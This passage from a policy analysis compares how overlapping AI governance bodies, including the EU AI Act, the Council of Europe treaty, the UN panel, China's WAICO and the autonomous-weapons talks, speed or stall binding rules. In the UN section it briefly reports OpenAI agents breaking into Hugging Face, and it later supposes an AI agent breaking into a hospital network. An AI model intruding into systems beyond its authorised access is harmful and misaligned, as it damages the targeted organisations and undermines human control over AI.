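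The draft would establish CAISI by statute, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Cybersecurity Dive reported that large developers would have to hire licensed auditors, who would report to CAISI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* put the penalty at $1 million per violation. In July the same six sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which went to committee on the 23rd, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

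Congress had passed none of this by early December, and other proposals would keep testing voluntary. A draft from the House Science Committee (2026) relies on agreements between CAISI and developers, as does most of the work in a Senate bill summarised in congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). An earlier Senate bill would have required government testing before release, but under the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

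### Preparation or substitute

Supporters of shared testing can point out that three institutes fixed a six-point disagreement within weeks, without a treaty or a vote. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument of this kind in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, comparing AI governance to the internet, which works although its technical standards come from a loose group of organisations with no central authority. They concede that engineers later had to add security that the internet's original design lacked. The comparison is also weaker for dangerous abilities, because a network operator needs a common protocol to connect its equipment, while an AI developer may lose a product launch by accepting a demanding test.

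The technical disputes are real. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposed US framework and found that its most important duties, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. The same paper says the framework also called for comparable company reports. The network's members have not agreed on how flexible a report template should be, as UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* acknowledges.

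Critics worry that governments will announce tests and pledges in place of rules. In *The AI Governance Arms Race*, Csernatoni (2024) called the summits "pageantry" that produced symbolic declarations and voluntary commitments, and correctly predicted that Paris would put growth ahead of safety. Her criticism is mainly of the summits rather than the institutes, but a minister can announce a joint test as easily as a declaration. But as with voluntary codes, no government is known to have said that it dropped a planned law because testing was under way.

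The United States came closest to substituting testing for rules. In spring 2026 the White House told Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI, while CAISI went on testing models by agreement. Less than three months later, however, legislators proposed to build legal duties around CAISI. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* linked this reversal to a change of mind by President Trump. CAISI did not cause the change, but its staff and testing experience gave the sponsors something to build on. Congress could still choose one of the voluntary versions, and the critics would then have a much better case.

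So far the record slightly favours the view that testing prepares for rules, but because of a national institute's work rather than the network's. The network has not yet sped up a binding rule anywhere. The AI Act was in force before the network existed, and the EU's code was out before the network had issued any guidance. The American audit proposal may be its best opportunity, because the network wrote its guidance for outside evaluators, the kind of organisation that CAISI would have to license.

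## The United Nations track and rival forums

Most governments do not belong to the G7, the OECD or the safety-institute network. Every UN member state has a vote in the General Assembly, but the Assembly did not set up its own AI bodies until 26 August 2025, almost two years after the Hiroshima code and a year after the AI Act entered into force. By then China had announced an organisation of its own. In autumn 2026 the American and Chinese presidents discussed AI directly.

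### What the General Assembly created

The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 without a vote, creating a scientific panel on AI and an annual conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments had promised both in the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement of September 2024, and took another eleven months to agree on what each could do.

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals, not as government representatives. They can publish one summary report a year and shorter briefs on particular subjects. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which lets the scientists warn of a danger but not recommend a rule against it.

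The Dialogue lasts at most two days a year and takes place alongside another UN meeting. Its two co-chairs write a summary, which governments do not negotiate. Neither body has its own budget. The UN Secretary-General has to support both from existing resources, though donors may contribute. In the session that opens in September 2027, the Assembly may decide whether to continue them.

Before then, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, which is set for May 2027, have to consult governments and seek "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. If they succeed, the UN will have an agreed list of subjects three years after the Compact.

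The restriction to non-military AI became stricter over successive drafts of the UN General Assembly resolution. The second revised draft mentioned the non-military domain only in describing the Compact. In the draft of 24 June 2025, the resolution itself "focuses on" that domain. The draft of 17 July also limited the activities of the panel and the Dialogue to it, and the Assembly adopted that wording. The drafts do not show which governments asked for the change.

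### What governments wanted from it

Of the large powers, the United States has been the most openly hostile to the UN track. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. In February 2026 the United States voted against the proposed members of the panel, whom the Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2. It still attended the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a White House adviser spoke there about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty.

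The EU's speaker asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. China describes the UN as the main venue for global AI rules while building another organisation. Many developing countries care most about getting computing power, skills and money. The South Centre, a think tank set up by developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress in its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), but a body without a budget cannot provide them.

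The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Dialogue. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A UN safety rule therefore faces an obstacle besides American opposition, because many of the governments that would have to vote for it want capacity-building more.

### What the Dialogue and the panel have produced

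The co-chairs counted delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Their summary covers the gap between rich and poor countries, human rights, child protection and international cooperation. It creates no duties, and the resolution had not asked for any. In a closed discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, some participants called the Dialogue the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract.

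The panel has moved faster than its mandate might suggest, first meeting on 3 March 2026 and releasing a preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue. The report covers seven areas, from AI science to child safety. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) gives the report's central warning that by the time evidence of a risk is clear, it may be too late to act. The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's work.

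On 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York, the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face that summer. The panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee control of more capable systems. The panel had planned to cover other subjects first, including the environment and child safety. It could change its plans within weeks because the resolution lets it choose its own topics and no government has to approve the text.

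This speed depends on governments continuing to trust the panel. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that a scientific body loses authority if it fails to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy. Critics will be able to act on any complaints when the Assembly reviews the panel's mandate.

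### Whether the limits protected other bodies

The UN's narrow mandate suits governments that prefer to make rules elsewhere. Participants in the Dialogue can discuss whether different approaches to AI governance are compatible, but the Dialogue has no power to rank or correct them, so the EU keeps control of the AI Act and the G7 keeps control of its code. A suspicious reader could conclude that members of the older bodies designed the UN track so that it would not threaten this control.

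The documents do not prove this. No draft mentions protecting the OECD, the G7 or the Council of Europe, and no official is on record asking the UN to wait for any of them. The evidence is weaker than it is for the EU's intervention in Strasbourg in 2022. There is also a simpler explanation. Any of the 193 governments could have forced a vote, and a text acceptable to all of them tends to be weak.

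The military exclusion is more suspicious, because governments narrowed the scope step by step. The exclusion left autonomous weapons to the talks in Geneva, where every participant has a veto. It also kept 40 independent scientists from assessing military AI, and a defence ministry might want that even if no other talks existed.

### China's organisation becomes a treaty

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) was little more than a proposal for its first year. No country announced that it would join until 16 July 2026, when 29 signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). They included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. Eight more soon followed, among them Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, as listed in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China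 Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The list does not include India or any EU or G7 country.

Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first to ratify and that there were now 38 founding members, according to the business news site Yicai (2026).

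The WAICO agreement needs two more ratifications to reach the three required for it to enter into force. The Framework Convention opened for signature 22 months earlier but still needs four more, so WAICO could come into legal existence first. However, the WAICO agreement sets up an organisation and places no duties on anyone who develops or uses AI.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviewed the agreement article by article. Like the UN bodies, WAICO is limited to civilian AI. Any state may apply to its Council, which decides on admission. Its tasks include training, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and coordinating "governance rules and technical standards". Members pay contributions based on the Universal Postal Union's classes. The organisation may also accept money from companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does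 not distort its purposes.

The Council is meant to decide by consensus. If that fails, it can decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting, provided two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 would make a quorum and 18, less than half the membership, could carry a decision. With only three members, two would make a quorum and both would have to agree. Magliveras says one vote would be enough, but that is true only if the other member abstains. His larger worry is sound, because the first three members could settle the organisation's budget and procedures before the other 35 have ratified.

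He also suggests that WAICO might one day adopt binding rules that the UN could hardly ignore, but its listed tasks don clearly give it that power. WAICO could gain influence sooner through technical standards. SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standardisation for European bodies, asks whether WAICO's open structure will lead to real pluralism or to the spread of Chinese-led standards. If a ministry in Zambia trains its staff and buys its systems through WAICO, it may adopt the standards that come with them long before its parliament considers an AI law.

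### Coding an organisation before it exists

Guey and colleagues tried to place WAICO among the other institutions in June 2026, a month before the signing. They coded fifteen instruments and institutions by the emphasis that each one's founding text puts on a set of principles, scoring each principle 0, 0.5 or 1. They then combined five of the scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

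A negative result means that rights and safety outweigh sovereignty and development, and a positive result means the reverse. A separate score for breadth of membership runs from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to every state.

| Institution or instrument | Orientation | Breadth |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 |
| BRICS statement on AI governance | +2.0 | 0.40 |
| China's 2023 AI governance initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 |
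| UNESCO recommendation | +1.0 | 1.00 |
| UN panel and Dialogue | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Safety-institute network | −1.0 | 0.25 |
| Framework Convention | −1.5 | 0.40 |
| AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 |

They concluded that WAICO would be the first standing organisation to open membership to all, apply no test of political values and centre its agenda on development. Of the other fourteen cases, only China's own 2023 initiative comes close, but it is a declaration rather than an organisation.

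The formula is slightly biased towards this result because it adds three principles and subtracts two, so a body that gave full weight to all five would score +1 rather than 0. This bias is too small to explain the gap between WAICO and the AI Act, but the UNESCO recommendation's +1.0 may reflect a balanced text rather than a lean towards sovereignty.

A deeper problem is that the researchers compared China's announcement, which could promise anything, with laws and treaties that governments had negotiated line by line. They tried to correct for this by reading only each body's statement of purpose and scoring its machinery separately. That makes the texts more comparable, but it cannot show how an organisation will spend its money or whose draft standards it will circulate.

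Critics could also say that WAICO's position looks unoccupied because the sample left out the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency with near-universal membership that has worked for decades on closing the digital divide. Guey and colleagues answer that the union is a technical agency and does not govern AI in general. This is fair, but it narrows their finding to one particular combination of features.

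The signing allows an early check of their predictions. They correctly expected members to come mostly from developing countries outside the Western-led bodies. SESEC lists 16 countries under Asia, 13 under Africa, five under Latin America and the Caribbean, and three under Europe. They also expected no political condition for joining, and the agreement contains none, though the Council could still turn an applicant away.

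Their third prediction was that few countries would belong to both WAICO and the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly wealthy democracies now attached to the OECD. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both. Kenya has joined WAICO and the safety-institute network, and Georgia has signed both WAICO's agreement and the Framework Convention. The overlap is small, as predicted, but these governments evidently do not see the forums as opposing camps, and they can get training from one and testing methods from another.

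WAICO's score of one out of five for its machinery is out of date. It now has a charter, a voting procedure and a list of members, which would raise its score to three, the same as the UN bodies, although it has not yet hired any staff.

There is little sign so far that WAICO is putting pressure on the older institutions, as scholars of competitive regime creation would expect a rival to do. Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise dismissed it as mainly for show, with few commitments. They also said, wrongly, that few African countries took part; ten of the 29 original signatories were African. Guey and colleagues think WAICO will most likely work as a caucus in which developing countries prepare a common position for larger forums. If so, its effect should be visible at the Dialogue in May 2027.

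### The American and Chinese channel

The United States and China could agree on a safety measure without any of these bodies. The UN panel found that the United States holds about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, so a rule that both countries enforced would cover most developers of the largest models.

After Presidents Trump and Xi held a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine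 Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. In November 2024, both governments' written accounts recorded that Presidents Biden and Xi wanted humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment was much narrower, but each government could cite the other's written account of it.

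A channel for American and Chinese officials to discuss AI incidents could help even without a treaty. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into an American hospital's network, officials could use the channel to find out quickly whether it was an attack or an accident. But the earlier record is discouraging, since the two governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and no second round followed.

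Other governments have reason to fear that a channel between the US and China will bypass them. Hospitals in France and Kenya may be running the same faulty model, and neither power is known to have promised to share what it learns. But participants in a discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the two powers cooperated on specific matters, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download. By this reasoning, a bilateral agreement would help the wider forums if the two governments brought its text to the UN or reported incidents to the panel. They had an early chance to do something similar in Geneva that same month.

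### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block any proposal.

| Date | Talks under the convention | Other forums |
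|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Governments agree to discuss the subject | |
| November 2017 | A formal group of government experts first meets | |
| November 2019 | Governments adopt eleven non-binding principles | |
| December 2021 | A review conference fails to agree on negotiations | |
| February 2023 | | Latin American and Caribbean governments call for a treaty; the United States issues a voluntary declaration on military AI |
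| November 2023 | Experts receive a mandate to draft "elements of an instrument" | A General Assembly committee votes 164 to 5 for a resolution on the subject |
| April 2024 | | Austria hosts a conference in Vienna |
| May 2025 | | The General Assembly holds consultations in New York |
| November 2026 | Governments agree to start developing rules | |

The decision of 21 November 2026 gives experts two years to draft a text, but governments left open whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The Secretary-General had asked in 2023 for a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

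The veto explains most of this delay better than other forums do, because hardly any other forums existed for the first nine years. Russia, the United States and a few others opposed a treaty, and its supporters had agreed to work in a body where that opposition was enough to block one.

The talks moved faster after rivals appeared. The General Assembly committee voted on 1 November 2023, and the convention's members gave their experts the stronger mandate sixteen days later. The Assembly can start treaty negotiations by majority vote, so a government that wanted to keep the subject in Geneva, where it had a veto, had reason to show that the talks there were making progress. The dates fit this explanation but do not prove it. Drones had also changed the war in Ukraine by then, which alone might have made governments more willing to act.

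Governments mostly used the older forum as their excuse for delay. Russia repeatedly argued that the convention was the right place for the subject and that a parallel process would undermine it. While the experts kept meeting, governments that wanted a treaty could also tell voters that work was under way.

The case that the American voluntary declaration of 2023 delayed a treaty is weaker. The declaration gave the United States something to offer in place of a treaty, and in 2026 the United States proposed another non-binding text. But American officials had opposed a treaty for years before they wrote the declaration. The United States voted for the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and, under a new president, against the next one in 2025. The change of government explains that reversal better than the existence of another forum does.

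The Shenzhen talks did not visibly help either. If both presidents believed that humans must always be involved in military decisions, their diplomats could have proposed that as a binding rule in Geneva. The United States instead asked for five years and no legal force. It was also updating the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which a presidential memorandum of 5 June had ordered done within 90 days. The international experts will therefore start drafting after the United States, one of the most important military powers, was due to finish revising its own rules.

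Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could have left the convention's talks, as landmine campaigners did. In October 1996, Canada invited willing governments to write a landmine ban, and 122 of them signed it fourteen months later. Supporters could also go through the General Assembly, which voted in December 2016 to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons. Governments adopted that treaty the following July, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. More than 120 countries say they want binding rules on autonomous weapons, which is enough to do the same, but the United States and Russia would probably not join the resulting treaty.

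Whether to leave depends on what a treaty without those powers would achieve. Campaigners point out that the landmine ban made the weapon disreputable even among some countries that never joined. But a landmine is easy to recognise, whereas the difference between a permitted drone and a forbidden one may lie in its software, which inspectors could not see from outside. A government worried about a neighbour's drones would also want the neighbour bound by the treaty too.

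The exclusions in the newer regimes have made this choice harder. The AI Act, the Framework Convention, the UN panel and Dialogue, and WAICO all leave out military AI or national defence. These exclusions made each instrument easier to agree on, but together they left the question of the strictest limits on AI to a forum where one government can block agreement. If the regimes overlapped on this question, supporters of a rule could pursue it elsewhere.

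The convention's most recent protocol, on explosives left behind after wars, needed 20 ratifications and entered into force three years after governments adopted it. If the experts finish on time in November 2028 and governments immediately adopt a binding protocol, the same pace would bring it into force in late 2031, eighteen years after the talks began.

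## Does overlap speed or stall binding rules

The AI Act went from proposal to first legal duty in less than four years. The Framework Convention has already taken longer, even counting only from the order to negotiate it, and still binds nobody. The Hiroshima code took five months but creates no legal duties. The table counts only completed months, up to 5 December 2026.

| Instrument | Proposal or mandate to adoption | Adoption to entry into force | Entry into force to first duty |
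|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | 21 April 2021 to 21 May 2024 = 37 | 21 May to 1 August 2024 = 2 | 1 August 2024 to 2 February 2025 = 6 |
| Framework Convention | 30 June 2022 to 17 May 2024 = 22 | Not reached; 30 so far | Not reached |
| Hiroshima code | 19 May to 30 October 2023 = 5 | None, as the code is voluntary | None |

The AI Act therefore took 45 months (37 + 2 + 6) to go from proposal to its first duties, the bans on certain uses. The rules on fines for breaking those bans applied six months later, in August 2025. The Commission could not fine makers of general-purpose models until 24 months after entry into force, or 63 months after the proposal.

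These starting points are not quite comparable. A Council of Europe committee had been studying a possible treaty since September 2019, about 56 months before the treaty was adopted. The G7 process also built on earlier work by the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, as *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) points out.

The treaty took 15 months less to go from mandate to adoption than the AI Act took to go from proposal to adoption. The Act still applied first because an EU regulation, unlike a treaty, needs no ratification. This difference in legal form explains more of the treaty's later start than the EU's 2022 pause, which delayed the treaty talks by between seven weeks and five months.

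### Two treaties on cybercrime

The Council of Europe has written treaties on new technologies before, and they give a rough idea of how long this one should take. In 1997 it decided to negotiate the Budapest Convention, the first international treaty on cybercrime (Council of Europe, *Milestones*). The UN General Assembly later adopted its own cybercrime treaty after five years of talks (Global Issues, *Sixty-five nations sign first UN treaty to fight cybercrime*, 2025). Convention 108+ modernises a data-protection treaty from 1981.

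| Treaty | Time to write | Ratifications needed | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention | 1997 to November 2001 | 5, including 3 Council of Europe members | In force 31 months after opening for signature |
| Convention 108+ | January 2011 to May 2018, 87 months | All parties or, after five years, 38 | 34 ratifications eight years after adoption |
| UN cybercrime convention | Five years, to December 2024 | 40 | 3 ratifications 11 months after opening |
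| Framework Convention | June 2022 to May 2024, 22 months | 5, including 3 Council of Europe members | 1 ratification 27 months after opening |

The Budapest Convention entered into force on 1 July 2004, after a three-month waiting period, so its fifth ratification must have come in March 2004, about 28 months after the convention opened for signature. The AI treaty has been open for 27 months and has one ratification, compared with four for the Budapest Convention at the same point.

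One reason may be which countries joined first. Eleven had joined the Budapest Convention by the end of 2005, and nine of them are EU members today: Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Denmark, Estonia, Hungary, Lithuania, Romania and Slovenia. The EU's rule for the AI treaty would have kept all nine out, leaving only Albania and North Macedonia. Under that rule, the Budapest Convention could not have entered into force before 2006, even if the EU had also joined.

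However, the AI treaty may have started slowly simply because the countries that can ratify it without EU permission are slow to join treaties. The same list shows that all 19 of these countries, the Council of Europe members outside the EU, eventually joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, but only two did so by 2005 and nine more by 2010. The United Kingdom and Switzerland took until at least 2011. The 19 also had a more practical reason to join that convention, which helps police get evidence from abroad.

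The UN treaty is a test of how a second, overlapping treaty affects the first, in this case the Budapest Convention. According to EU Cyber Direct, Russia had repeatedly tried to replace the convention, and EU countries opposed those attempts. Roberts and colleagues note that some other governments refused to ratify the convention because they had not helped draft it, and pushed for a UN process instead.

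The UN rival does not seem to have slowed the Budapest Convention's growth. By the Council of Europe's count, 36 countries joined the convention between 2011 and 2021, or 3.3 a year, and another 15 joined between 2022 and April 2026, or 3.5 a year. The Council of Europe's *Papua New Guinea becomes the 82nd Party to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) reports one more in May 2026. All the newcomers it names since 2022 are outside Europe, so the organisation may have recruited harder once it had a competitor, although nothing in the record connects any country's decision to join with the UN talks.

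By 25 September 2026, the UN cybercrime treaty had 95 signatories, including the EU, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* page. Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified it. More than 40 of the signatories also belong to the Budapest Convention. The UN treaty's definitions largely follow those of the Budapest Convention, according to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime* page, but the negotiations still took five years.

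Ratification can also be slow where EU countries are free to take part. In May 2022, the Council of Europe opened for signature a second protocol to the Budapest Convention on sharing electronic evidence. Fifty-two countries have signed it, but by April 2026 only Serbia, Japan, Hungary and Costa Rica had ratified it.

### The data-protection treaty and the GDPR

Convention 108+ is the closest parallel to the AI treaty, because the EU was rewriting its own law on the same subject at the same time. An expert committee agreed on a draft in November 2012. Six months later, the EU authorised the Commission to negotiate. A committee of governments discussed the draft in 2013 and 2014, then did not meet again until its last meeting in June 2016, seven weeks after the EU adopted the GDPR, its general data-protection law.

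*Draft Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (Comte, 2017), a report to the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, says the text this committee approved differed "very little" from the 2012 draft. Three and a half years had therefore passed with hardly any visible change. The Council of Europe's *Background* page refers to "synchronization with the EU reform", and its commentary on the treaty describes the two efforts as running in parallel.

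This looks like a longer version of the 2022 pause, but the evidence for deliberate delay is weaker. None of these documents records anyone asking the committee to wait for the GDPR. Another possible explanation is that the governments spent the time arguing and ended up close to where they began.

The next two years are easier to explain, because in late 2017 the Council of Europe's ministers still disagreed on four points. Two came from the EU's separate legal system: whether EU countries could restrict transfers of personal data to other parties, and how many votes the EU should have. The other two were exceptions and the number of ratifications the text should need.

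Their compromise on voting could be a model for the dispute over the EU's 27 votes under the AI treaty. Under the compromise, the EU may cast one vote for each member state that has joined the convention, but decisions need a four-fifths majority. Rulings on a country's compliance also need a majority of the parties outside the EU, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Council Decision authorising Member States to ratify* (2018).

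The Commission wanted EU countries to ratify Convention 108+ quickly, because only states could join until it was in force. *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (Council of Europe, 2026) reports that the treaty still had only 34 of the 38 ratifications it needed when Moldova joined. Those 34 are almost seven times the number the AI treaty requires. Comte had thought that an agreement by the end of 2016 could ideally bring the modernised treaty into force in 2018. The high threshold has caused more of the delay since then than the dispute with the EU has.

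### What the statistical studies measure

No published study seems to have measured whether dense regime complexes take longer to produce binding rules, or produce weaker ones. The closest large study is by Reinsberg and Westerwinter, who compared 534 intergovernmental organisations in pairs. They argued that governments designing a new organisation borrow from existing ones with similar members, subjects and tasks, and their regression analyses supported this. Overlapping organisations therefore tend to have similar designs.

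That result is about how governments build organisations, so it is not direct evidence about the rules those organisations write. Pratt's work on election monitoring and development finance is more relevant because it covers changes in policy, but it does not measure their timing. Henning and Pratt compared cooperation and compliance in only five complexes. *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026) compares AI with other policy fields, which could help in choosing cases for a larger study.

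Such a study would need to include unfinished treaties. If it counted only treaties in force, it would leave out any that overlap had blocked, and overlap would look harmless. It would also have to account for disagreement among governments, which can cause both overlap and delay. Governments that dislike one institution's approach may set up another, and the same disagreement may hold up the rules in both.

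### Delay, competition and content

The Council of Europe talks best fit the claim that overlap delays rules. In 2022 the EU asked for more time because its own law was unfinished, and no other AI case has such clear evidence of both a request for delay and the reason for it. That delay was short, but the EU's control over ratification may cause a much longer one, judging by which countries joined the Budapest Convention first.

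The same claim fits the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models least well. Those duties began on the date set in the original Act, despite the G7's code and an attempt by three large EU governments to rely on codes instead of law.

The best evidence that competition between forums speeds up rule-making comes from the talks on autonomous weapons, where the experts got a stronger mandate soon after the General Assembly took up the subject in 2023. But this sped up only the drafting, and three years later there is still no binding rule. In climate policy, Cihon and colleagues write, some people similarly credit a US-led partnership in the Asia-Pacific with getting around a deadlock in the UN talks, but the commitments it secured were non-binding.

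The Council of Europe's AI treaty gives the least support to the idea that competition speeds up binding rules. China's rival organisation gave governments that prefer the Council's approach a reason to bring the treaty into force first, but none has ratified it since the rival's founders signed their agreement in July 2026. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) page for November lists no action on the AI treaty. This is a short test, though, and the Chinese organisation has not yet written any rules to compete with.

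The third claim, that overlap changes the content of rules more than their speed, best fits the definition of an AI system. Both the AI Act and the treaty used the OECD's wording, which probably saved only a few negotiating sessions. EU influence on the treaty went beyond definitions. Hoxtell traces several of its features to the AI Act, including obligations that vary with risk and controlled environments for testing new systems. His source is an interview with a Commission representative, who had an interest in claiming credit. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, also presented the treaty this way when the EU signed it, writing that "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global," according to Eunews.

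Data protection shows the same influence. The Commission described Convention 108+ as fully in line with the GDPR, and *Renewing Convention 108* (2016) called the Council of Europe's efforts "GDPR Lite".

The AI Omnibus fits the third claim worst. It postponed the duties on high-risk uses by 12 to 16 months to wait for the standards bodies, but left most of the requirements themselves unchanged.

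These cases come from different stages of rule-making, which may explain why all three claims have some support. During drafting, negotiators can copy from another text or narrow their own to fit it, which greatly affects the content. After adoption, the text is mostly settled, so another body's work can mainly affect when people have to obey it. The 2022 pause is an exception because it delayed drafting, but it was much shorter than the waits after adoption. Competition seems to have the earliest effect, by getting governments to start making rules.

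### Other causes of delay

President Trump took office less than five months after the AI treaty opened for signature, so he has been president for most of the wait for ratifications. The EU has claimed sole competence for the entire wait, so it is impossible to tell from the dates alone how much each has contributed to the delay.

The treaty's rules allow it to enter into force without the United States, and nothing Washington has done prevents Norway or Switzerland from ratifying it. Hoxtell thinks the American absence makes the treaty less likely to gain support elsewhere, which is plausible but hard to measure. The change of administration cannot explain the 2022 pause, because the United States was active in the talks at the time.

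Lobbying explains little about the treaty. Hoxtell found that business representatives realised early that it would cause them few problems, and that far fewer attended the plenaries after the committee released a consolidated draft in July 2023. American companies expected no new rules from it. European companies would have to follow the AI Act anyway, so the overlap removed a reason for them to lobby. Companies lobbied harder over the AI Act. They failed to keep the duties on general-purpose models out of it, but their calls for a pause may have helped delay the high-risk duties.

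Technical difficulty best explains that delay, since the experts had not finished the standards. It also made the original negotiations harder. The Commission wrote its proposal before ChatGPT was released, so EU legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models while negotiating the rest of the law.

EU lawmaking is slow even without these problems. The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, 51 months after the Commission proposed it in January 2012. The AI Act took 37 months. One comparison cannot establish how long EU laws normally take, and the two laws differ in many ways, but there is no sign here that the work of the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe slowed the AI Act.

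In treaty talks, EU procedure and regime overlap are partly the same cause of delay. The other countries have to wait for the Commission's mandate or continue without an EU position, as they did in 2022. With Convention 108+, the mandate came half a year after the experts agreed on a draft. Some of the delay that looks strategic may just be the time 27 governments take to authorise a negotiator.

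### If there had been only one body

If the EU had been the only institution working on AI, it would probably have adopted the AI Act at about the same time. Its negotiators might have needed a few more sessions to settle on a definition without the OECD. The high-risk duties would still have been late, because the standards were late for reasons that had little to do with other AI treaties or codes. People outside the EU would have had no prospect of a treaty, but so far that treaty has given them no legal protection.

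Suppose that only the Council of Europe had been making binding AI rules, and that its negotiators had met the ministers' deadline of 15 November 2023. After negotiations ended, the actual treaty took about two months to adopt and almost four more to open for signature. On that schedule, it would have opened for signature in May 2024. At the pace of the Budapest Convention, it would have entered into force 31 months later, in December 2026.

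Without the AI Act, the treaty would have come into force sooner than it now will, but the first legal duties on companies would probably have come later. A company in Spain would have faced no EU ban on social scoring in February 2025. Spain and every other country would have had to ratify the treaty and decide how to apply it to private businesses. Some governments might have passed their own AI laws in the meantime, but others would have had less reason to hurry.

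The G7 alone would have produced a voluntary code. A new global agency might have produced something stronger, but probably not soon. Cihon and colleagues observe that central regimes for new technologies are hard to agree on when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know much more than governments. They thought both conditions closely matched AI in 2020, and the first still applies because computing power is concentrated in the United States and China.

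These findings rest on very few cases. Of the four treaties compared here, only the Budapest Convention is known to have entered into force, so only one completed wait for entry into force is available for comparison. The cases are also not independent, because EU countries took part in all four negotiations and the Council of Europe wrote three of the texts. The duties on general-purpose models began on time, which is enough to reject the view that overlap always delays binding rules. But the cases are too few and too closely related to support an estimate of how many months overlap usually adds or saves.

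If four countries outside the EU ratify the AI treaty in 2027, the EU's control over its own members' ratification will have caused little delay. If they do not, it will stay unclear for longer whether that control slowed the treaty, because most of the 19 Council of Europe members that are free to ratify also took more than four years to join the Budapest Convention. The EU could test this more clearly by authorising a few willing members to ratify and seeing how quickly they did.
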